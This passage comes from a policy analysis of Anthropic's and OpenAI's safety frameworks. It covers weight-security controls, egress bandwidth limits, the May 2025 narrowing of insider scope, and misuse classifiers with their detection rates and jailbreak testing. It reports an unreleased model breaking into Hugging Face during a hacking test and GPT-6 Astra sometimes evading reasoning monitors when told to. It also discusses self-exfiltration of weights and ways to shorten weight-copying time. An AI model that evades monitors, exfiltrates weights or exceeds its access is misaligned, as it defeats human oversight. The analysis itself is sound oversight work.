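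Outside review might have helped, but only if it checked whether the classifiers were running. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside researchers criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of a later model's chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders early access to study other dangers. They wanted assessors to see the non-public data and get answers to follow-up questions. But their main concern was whether the model could help design new weapons, and an expert could answer that correctly without noticing that a setting had turned the classifiers off for some users.

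A much simpler test would probably have exposed the gap in its first week. Anthropic could have sent a few forbidden questions through every route to the model each day and checked that the system blocked them and recorded the attempts. In May 2025, Anthropic promised to keep monitoring whether its safeguards remained sufficient, but the warning signs it listed mostly help it notice when attackers get better at beating the classifiers. They would not reveal that the classifiers had never been applied to a group of users.

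## What was built to protect model weights, and was the requirement narrowed to fit?

To meet the security standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls against the theft of model weights. Eight days before putting the standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that run the model. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but critics suspected that the company could not meet the earlier version.

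### The attackers in scope

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The requirement covers activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets at once with known methods. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

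Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully add to the harm they could do. A state that wants biological weapons, for example, can hire biologists. The argument is weaker if a state that steals the weights then leaks them or loses them to someone else.

The security standard requires Anthropic to map the threats, follow industry security frameworks and extend them where necessary, plan audits, and document how its partners' systems meet the same standard. The policy names many types of control, but mostly as ones Anthropic "expects" to include. Like the deployment standard, the security standard doesn't quantify how hard the weights must be to steal.

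Outsiders have far less evidence about Anthropic's security than about its classifiers. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak Claude, but only people Anthropic hires or invites can legally try to break into its systems. The company also has good reason to keep details of its defences private. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from Anthropic's descriptions.

### Approval, allowlists and signed code

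In its activation report, Anthropic considered six ways a theft could begin or progress. A thief might infect an employee's laptop, tamper with software that Anthropic depends on, break into an office, attack the company's cloud systems, turn limited access into wider access, or copy the data out. A complete theft usually combines several of these steps, so a control that blocks one can stop it.

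Two-party control protects the weights even if an attacker takes over an employee's account. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Two employees acting together could still get access, as could one who gives a colleague a plausible excuse. Anthropic wrote about this control in July 2023, two months before it published the first RSP, so the idea did not come from the ASL-3 requirement.

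Allowlisting protects employees' computers by letting only approved programs run. This blocks even new malware, which traditional antivirus software can miss because it looks for programs known to be harmful. Anthropic claims only that its allowlist and detection software together block "less sophisticated malware". A skilled attacker can sometimes misuse an approved program, especially on the computers of engineers, who need powerful tools.

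Other controls protect Anthropic's code. A thief who can't reach the weights could alter a program that has access to them, for instance by making a backup tool send a second copy elsewhere. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic now requires a cryptographic signature on each change, which ties the change to whoever made it. Some changes need additional reviews, and particular teams are responsible for critical files. Claude helps review routine changes, especially small updates to code that has already passed review. This saves engineers' time but gives an attacker a reason to disguise a harmful change as a small update.

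The security plans Anthropic published in October 2024 also included sweeps of its offices for hidden surveillance equipment and decoys, such as fake model weights that would raise an alarm if anyone touched them. By February 2026, the controls Anthropic listed in its first Risk Report included hourly logins for staff with privileged cloud access and a rule that rejects sensitive requests from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid.

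Anthropic acknowledges that most of this is good practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations. It also said in October 2024 that many of the measures on its list were already in place. The count of more than 100 new controls is therefore a better measure of the amount of work than of its novelty.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic described its egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as more unusual and experimental. The October 2024 plans did not include them among their 17 groups of security measures, so Anthropic either added them during the following seven months or had kept them out of the public list.

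The idea relies on the size of the weights, which Anthropic puts at several terabytes:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights / permitted rate

The table applies this to a model of 2 terabytes. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Permitted rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share copied in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | All of it |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 43% |
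| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 4% |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 0.4% |

Without an effective limit on transfer speed, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone read the first alert. At 1 megabyte a second, the security team would have three weeks to notice. An attempt to exceed that rate would be suspicious, and the system could block the traffic.

A low limit need not interfere much with serving customers, because text files are small. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 300 such answers each second. Few valuable secrets besides model weights are so much larger than the data that normally leaves the same machines. Under the same limit, a thief could steal a customer list or the source code of a training program in seconds.

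Anthropic also found that setting the limits made unusual traffic easier to recognise, because its engineers first had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why. The company saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

But a network limit only delays a thief, who can shorten the delay. Storing each weight at a quarter of the original precision shrinks 2 terabytes to half a terabyte and cuts the 23 days to about 6, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. If the limit applied separately to each of ten exits, a thief who used all ten could take the full 2 terabytes in 2.3 days. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

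Exceptions to the controls are another weakness. Anthropic has to move complete copies of its models, for example to the cloud companies that offer Claude, so some routes must allow large transfers, and a thief would look for those routes. When Anthropic activated the standard, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as unfinished work.

The limits were also unfinished. They were the most original security measure and were in place when the standard took effect, but they were not yet low enough to serve their main purpose of making it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. Anthropic called them "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough only "over time."

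### Staffing and audits

Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. Anthropic counted this as fulfilling the commitment, which is a fair reading of the wording. But in a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% would be only two people above the minimum, so the result depends on which jobs count as adjacent. The size of a security team is also only a rough guide to how effective it is.

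The standard requires audit plans rather than good audit results. Anthropic expected the plans to include independent checks of its threat assessment, attacks by well-known red-teamers, and an audit that tests a sample of the controls to see whether they work in practice.

Sampling matters because a sound design can fail in use, as the misuse classifiers did when a single setting switched them off for contractors. Suppose 5% of requests for the weights skipped the second approval. Reading the design documents would not reveal this, but an auditor who checked 50 requests at random would have only about an 8% chance of missing it (0.95^50).

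By May 2025, outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called important suggestions. The activation report doesn't describe the suggestions or give results from a sampling audit. It lists several certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which auditors check a company's security practices against general criteria. These certifications are evidence of a competent security programme, but many ordinary companies have them, and they don't show that a criminal group would fail to steal a model.

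The RSP also called for a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures. The review was to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so reviewers could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on its security without having to judge whether the security was good enough.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect in March, lists internal employees among the attackers in scope. In a footnote, the company promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 replaced the footnote on 14 May with a promise to mitigate "basic insider risk" that excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

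The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the new footnote defines it by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone, even a junior engineer, who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker who has no such access and cannot request it is a basic insider.

| Person who might steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
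|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to the systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Employee who has access or can request it | In scope | Out of scope |
| Employee working for a state, but not highly sophisticated | In scope in the footnote, out of scope in the main text | Out of scope |
| Highly sophisticated employee working for a state | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The new footnote excluding everyone who works for a state removed a contradiction, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded states that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The substantial change concerns ordinary employees with access, who are the people best placed to steal the weights.

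The new boundary is odd given two-party control, which applies to employees who request temporary access to the weights. The standard no longer covers theft by anyone who can make such a request. The control still helps against an outside criminal who has taken over such an employee's account. It also makes theft by the employee harder, but Anthropic no longer claims to be highly protected against that.

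Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. The chemical and biological threat it was worried about involves many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to that risk. The security standard also applies to models that can automate AI research, but Anthropic's main concern with those was AI systems sabotaging its work, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

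The argument about jailbreaks was reasonable in 2025. Stealing several terabytes from a guarded system is surely harder than finding a universal jailbreak was then. A novice would also struggle to run a stolen model of that size because it needs a lot of specialised hardware. However, the risk depends on how many people could end up using the stolen model, and Anthropic counted only the possible thieves. One employee could publish the weights or sell them to a criminal group that rents out access. In the activation report eight days later, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would give attackers the long, unrestricted access "central to our threat model".

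Critics raised this problem and several others soon after the activation. Outsiders didn't know how many employees had access to systems that "process" weights, and the phrase could cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into companies by hijacking an employee's account, so the critics doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised crime without also being protected against its employees. This goes a little too far, because a hijacker usually lacks the employee's physical key and may be on the wrong network. Anthropic can therefore stop some hijackers without being able to stop the employee. The critics also thought that a model able to automate AI research would be very valuable to a less careful company or a hostile state, so its theft would matter a great deal.

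They were most suspicious of the timing. Under the policy, Anthropic had to apply the security standard once it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. If it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security did not meet the old wording, it was in breach until it changed the wording.

There are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have made its decision about the model after 14 May. It may have used temporary measures, which the policy allowed, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Or it may have believed that it met both versions and wanted clearer wording. Neither the changelog nor the activation report gives the date of the decision, so outsiders can't tell. The critics thought that somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was not very dangerous and that other companies had promised less. They objected because the public had to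 take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

Anthropic logged the change publicly, with its reasons and a marked-up copy. But it could have given the same reasons a year earlier, since nothing about novices, jailbreaks or its number of employees had recently changed. Its reasoning has also shifted. In the February 2026 Risk Report, it again excluded sophisticated insiders, together with the most capable state attackers, saying that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had said that this protection was unnecessary. Both statements can be true, but the 2026 explanation is much closer to what the critics suspected.

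### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their customers, and all three also develop or sell competing AI models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka pointed out that the weights can be no safer than these data centres. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but Habryka argued that if senior executives at a cloud company approved a theft, their team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and Anthropic probably couldn't stop it.

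Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every environment and that the company had made no exceptions for cloud partners. In the activation report, Anthropic had said that partners must have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. Clinton later referred Habryka to the May 2025 change, under which sophisticated insiders are out of scope.

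That reply answers the objection only if "insider" includes the staff of other companies. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the RSP at Anthropic since January 2025, defended this reading by citing a US government definition of insider threats based on authorised access. He thought it made sense to group people with similar access because they pose similar security problems. Habryka replied that everyone he had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy's list says "internal employees", which supports his reading.

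Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disputed this, saying that most of the people concerned worked at Anthropic and that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had been thinking of permission to use the weights themselves, but the footnote refers to access to systems that process them, which could include a technician who maintains the servers. Karnofsky could not explain why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way, even after asking colleagues.

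Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky considered such a theft likely. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would find an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve one with AI at its present level, and another commentator noted that they would risk prison. But the RSP commits Anthropic to protecting against types of attacker, whether or not an attack is likely, and a rival that hosts the weights has both the motive and the opportunity to steal them.

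Karnofsky later said he understood the standard to cover partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic met it. He had also promised to push for clearer wording, but the February 2026 Risk Report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. If two well-informed people can disagree about whether the standard covers thousands of people who could steal the weights, it is too vague for an outsider to check.

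### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. When the new version appeared, he said the old policy's effect on security had been a mixture of success and failure.

He credited the RSP with a concerted effort across the company. Anthropic built up its security staff and skills faster, focused more on protecting model weights and worked harder on egress limits. He was confident only that the faster growth in staff and skills was good. He thought the egress limits were a fairly good bet, though he could see the case against them. He was no longer sure that protecting weights should take so much priority over other kinds of security.

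Karnofsky's main worry was that Anthropic had done too little routine security work because the standard directed its efforts elsewhere. This work involves fixing a company's many small weaknesses, such as overly broad permissions. It protects against many kinds of attack but attracts less attention than a new defence for model weights.

Karnofsky also reported that Anthropic's staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he judged that Anthropic probably met this weaker version even without egress limits.

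If he is right, Anthropic put much of its effort into a control that the looser reading of the security requirement didn't call for, and still could not meet the stricter reading. Confusion over which reading applied may even have helped, because people who believed in the stricter goal had a reason to build more. But it also meant that the company could not clearly fail, since whatever it built would satisfy somebody's understanding of the standard.

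Karnofsky wanted to replace the old policy, so its faults supported his case. But he also acknowledged shortcomings that Anthropic had little reason to advertise, which makes him more credible. Together with the timing and Anthropic's 2026 explanation, his account suggests that the company narrowed the wording to match what it could achieve. This evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic had been in breach, because the old promise to mitigate "most" insider risk was loose enough to allow an interpretation that was easier to meet.

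### RAND's levels as a yardstick

The RSP lists *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, among the guidance Anthropic should follow where appropriate. The report defines five security levels by which attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

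Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard, which aimed to stop "most opportunistic attackers", is close to RAND's level 2. ASL-3 is close to level 3, since both cover organised crime and corporate espionage. But RAND's level 3 also included insiders, and since May 2025 ASL-3 has excluded those with the best opportunity to steal, so its stated aim now falls somewhat short of level 3. Anthropic's actual protection may be better or worse than that aim. Levels 4 and 5 concern the state attackers that Anthropic left to later standards.

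### Evidence from 2026

In the best-documented breach since then, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that the route stayed open for several weeks and that the model was available through it for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic closed it within a day of learning about it. Nobody took any weights or reached the company's core networks.

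The intruders reached only the model's answers, which is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights. The slow detection is less reassuring, because Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April, after the route had been open for weeks. In the example above, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second needs 23 days, so a similar delay in detecting a breach of the systems that hold the weights could give a thief enough time to take them. Anthropic monitors those systems more closely than a contractor platform, and a large transfer should be easier to spot than misuse of a key. Still, the flaw was an ordinary weakness in access control, the kind of problem Karnofsky feared Anthropic had neglected.

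AI agents have also become a new kind of insider. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic considered whether a model might copy its own weights out of the company and run elsewhere. Egress limits help here too, because they slow any transfer, whoever or whatever starts it. But according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's monitoring of how its staff use AI still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive computing clusters.

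Meanwhile, a stolen copy of the weights has become more valuable. According to ai.rud.is, the publicly available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its skill at cyberattacks. The main difference is that broader classifiers guard Fable 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

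## Have other companies' frameworks led to new safeguards?

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI launched its first product under biological safeguards required by its own framework. The same framework later led to safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI's is the best-documented case outside Anthropic of a requirement producing new engineering. The evidence on Google DeepMind and xAI is less encouraging.

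### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping novices make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger, such as a novel pathogen. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a High model, and even during development of a Critical one.

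A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI had rewritten this framework on 15 April 2025, three months before the launch, when it already expected to have High models soon. The new version narrowed the list of risks by dropping persuasion and moving nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by re-running its capability tests on the protected model. It called that approach flawed, with some reason, because a model that refuses the test questions will score badly even if a simple jailbreak would unlock the answers. But outsiders can check a test score against a limit more easily than they can check the replacement, a case-by-case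 assessment of each safeguard. OpenAI lists many possible safeguards in the framework but says the list should not be treated as a checklist.

The requirement for biological weapons survived the rewrite, however, and it soon applied.

### The biological safeguards

ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code for the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High capability as a precaution, much as Anthropic had taken a precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4.

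OpenAI trained the model to refuse any help with weapons and to give only general answers on "dual-use" biology, which can be used for both medicine and weapons. It then added two automated checks on all of the product's traffic, which includes the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier first flags text about biology. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, then compares the flagged text with a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it.

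The fast classifier therefore identifies only a message's topic, not whether it is dangerous. This makes its task easy, but a biology question disguised as something else might never reach the reasoning model. The classifier also covered only biology, although OpenAI treated the launch as High for chemical weapons too. Anthropic's first classifiers had the same limit.

OpenAI also scans conversations for people who seem to be working on a biological weapon. It can ban them, try to stop them from returning under new accounts and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. To test the system, OpenAI ran two days of its red-teamers' traffic through it without special treatment. The system flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned all their accounts. Researchers in fields such as biodefence can apply for a trusted-access programme, which OpenAI was still building at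 launch. It gives vetted users detailed answers on dual-use biology but still blocks help with weapons.

OpenAI published detection rates for both checks. The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology content in a sample resembling real traffic. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Because the reasoning model sees only what the classifier passes on, the share of difficult cases that the two would catch together is roughly

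0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

So about one dangerous exchange in five would get past both checks. The estimate is rough, because the two rates come from different test sets and a well-disguised exchange might get past both checks. An attacker would also have to get past the model's own training. The model responded safely to 87.9% of the hardest prompts from expert red-teamers, up from 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not rate High. Because the reasoning model was strict, about 35% of its flags on the difficult set were wrong.

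### Who tested them

UK AISI found seven universal attacks on early versions over four rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI had given it the reasoning model's private chain of thought and the text of the content policy, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI fixed all seven and promised to give the institute the updated system for further testing, so the institute had yet to retest at least the final version when the product came out.

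FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three attacks that beat some of its defences but not all. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure.

OpenAI ran a further test on novices, who had an hour to answer questions about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI had designed the test to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. OpenAI also thinks an attacker would need the model for weeks or months, far longer than the hour the novices had.

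The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the precautionary rating and the outside testing. NTI's *Risky Business* nevertheless treats it as an open question whether the safeguards can prevent misuse. OpenAI argued that universal jailbreaks would be hard to find and that it would discover and fix public ones quickly. Anthropic had made nearly the same argument in May, and it is just as weak against jailbreaks that stay private.

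### Cybersecurity at the High level

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It first applied this rating in February 2026 to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, again without definitive evidence. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company called its cyber safeguards the most comprehensive it had deployed and said they included safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access and enforcement against abusers. A month later it extended the approach to a general-purpose model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

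Trusted access matters more in cybersecurity than in biology. Few people have a good reason to ask how to spread a virus, but defenders look for software flaws every day and need much the same help as attackers. OpenAI therefore warned security professionals that the monitors might interrupt their work, and invited those who needed a more permissive model to apply for one. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a system that can temporarily limit a developer's account while the company reviews suspicious activity.

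The outside evidence on these safeguards is mixed. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak of a later model, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do, and used automated red-teaming to find more universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which may reflect these improvements, but the leaderboard's searches for jailbreaks were also less intensive than UK AISI's.

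The framework also required OpenAI to have safeguards against a High cyber model itself misbehaving before using the model internally on a large scale. In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking skills, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the break-in to OpenAI's decision to revise its framework.

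The problem was therefore partly a gap in coverage, as with Anthropic's contractors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. It is debatable whether this broke the framework, because a test may not count as large-scale internal deployment. But the framework's wording was aimed at this kind of danger, and the danger appeared where the safeguards were not running.

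### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI introduced its most extensive new safeguards with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Both the break-in and the framework prompted these safeguards, and the dates help distinguish the effect of each.

After the break-in, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly. It also began to require monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all other use of Astra with tools only after this announcement. Much of the new system was therefore a response to the incident, but the framework explains why it covers so much of Astra's activity.

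Simple detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These examine what the model did and, where available, its written reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Anthropic's misuse classifiers need far less, but they do a different job. OpenAI runs a similar monitor on the public version of Astra.

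OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each set from an attacker whose work it had not used in training. The figures exclude the effect of the classifiers that protect the model in normal use.

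A safeguard that reads a model's reasoning gets weaker as the model learns to control that reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. However, OpenAI had not seen it do so on a comparable scale without being told to, and Astra broke fewer security rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

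The card describes only one outside test for cyberattacks in detail, and that test measured Astra's abilities rather than its safeguards. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts watched it take over a hardened browser. OpenAI adopted the Critical rating, which was stricter than Irregular's results alone would have supported.

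It is harder to judge whether the safeguards met the framework's wording. The definition of Critical was the same in August 2026 as in April 2025, so OpenAI did not move the threshold as Astra approached it. But in 2025 the company had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified them. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. That complied with the framework only if the new controls count as the required specification. *Path to Astra* comes close to providing one, since it requires OpenAI to guard against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. However, OpenAI published it two days before the release, when the safeguards already existed. The company wrote the standard and built the safeguards in the same month, so the two were likely to match.

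| OpenAI safeguards | What triggered them | Wording beforehand | Who tested them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, from July 2025 | OpenAI could not rule out that ChatGPT agent was High | Rewritten three months earlier | UK AISI, its US counterpart, FAR.AI and hired experts |
| Cyber (High), from February 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High | Threshold set in April 2025 | UK AISI, on the later GPT-5.5 |
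| Cyber (Critical), from August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in, then Astra's test results | Threshold unchanged, safeguards unspecified until 2026 | OpenAI, with some outside red-teaming |

### Did Anthropic's policy spread?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and it counts this among the policy's successes. It pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months and that some companies had since built classifiers against biological weapons. The evidence for these claims differs.

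The claim about frameworks is plausible, since OpenAI published its first one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. But METR had already introduced the idea to the field, so both companies may have taken it from METR. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework provides firmer evidence. It states in a footnote that its new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated RSP, and in another it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track. The companies clearly read each other's policies, and Anthropic was not the only source of ideas.

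In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause, similar to one in Anthropic's policy, that lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI's version is stricter in some respects, because the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor. There is no evidence that OpenAI copied the clause, but if companies learn from each other's policies, they can also learn ways to loosen requirements.

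The case that Anthropic influenced OpenAI's classifiers is weaker. OpenAI launched its biological checks two months after Anthropic, but it said they built on more than a year of work, so that work began before Anthropic published its ASL-3 plans in October 2024. The designs also differed. OpenAI combined a topic classifier with a general reasoning model, while Anthropic had trained separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Anthropic later put a classifier that uses little compute in front of a stronger one, as OpenAI already had, so if either company borrowed that idea, it was Anthropic.

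A simpler explanation is that both companies had the same problem at the same time. By mid-2025, neither could rule out that its best model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and each had a rule for that situation. Anthropic may still have made OpenAI's decision easier by showing that a company could run such classifiers without ruining its product. That would be a benefit, but a smaller one than a requirement spreading from one company to another.

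Similar frameworks at other companies have not produced similar protection. Google DeepMind uses early-warning thresholds, which are test results set below the dangerous level to give the company time to prepare. Whatever safeguards those warnings prompted, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in the *AI Security Leaderboard*. So did Grok 4.5 from xAI, which also has a framework. Almost three years after Anthropic's first policy, the strong results came from the two companies that had each said a model might have crossed a threshold and published a detailed defence of their safeguards. Two companies are too few to prove that this made the difference, and both may just have spent more on the problem.

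### The laws that now require frameworks

Anthropic also says that the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. This is likely, since the rules call for developers to create and publish the kind of document that companies were already writing. But a dozen companies had adopted the practice by the end of 2025, so it is hard to credit any one of them.

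The laws were probably at most a minor reason for the first safeguards. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had launched their biological classifiers. The EU published its code only a week before ChatGPT agent came out. But both companies could see regulation coming, and they may have acted partly to be ready for it.

The Astra safeguards are weaker evidence that a purely voluntary requirement can lead a company to add safeguards. By August 2026, California required OpenAI to comply with its own published framework, so ignoring the Critical threshold could have been illegal as well as bad for its reputation.

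Legal duties may also have widened the range of risks that OpenAI covers. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The EU code singles out the same four risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the document at least partly to comply. Manipulation is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework in April 2025 on the grounds that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm.

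But a law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less and to use vague wording instead of numerical targets they could miss.

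## Did the requirement cause the work?

Anthropic credits the RSP with its misuse classifiers, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, has explained how he thinks it produced them. Some of the supporting evidence predates the classifiers. But nearly all of it comes from Anthropic employees, and the company later built similar protection against a harm that the ASL-3 standard didn't cover.

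In its February 2026 review of the RSP, Anthropic wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave the classifiers as its example. This is a fairly modest claim, because an incentive can just speed up work that would have happened anyway. Karnofsky went further, saying he believes Claude resists jailbreaks better on the topics the classifiers cover than it would have without something very like the RSP. He said researchers made the classifiers a priority largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But he attributed much of the policy's effect to the later work of getting the whole company to run the classifiers properly.

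### How a rule can coordinate a company

A research team can train a good classifier by itself, but protecting a product takes many other people. Engineers have to build the classifier into the systems that serve Claude, keep it fast and cheap to run, and adapt those systems whenever the classifier changes. Someone has to answer customers whose harmless requests are blocked and decide who deserves an exemption. The cloud companies that offer Claude have to run the same classifiers under the same rules. Many of these people have different managers and other urgent work, and they don't all agree about which uses are dangerous.

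Karnofsky thought that without the RSP some people would have worked hard on jailbreaks and others would not, leaving Claude poorly protected. Small lapses by several groups can add up. Suppose protection depends on six groups, each with an 80% chance of doing its part properly. If they act independently, the chance that all six do so is 0.8^6, or 26%. If each group's chance is 97%, the combined chance is 83%.

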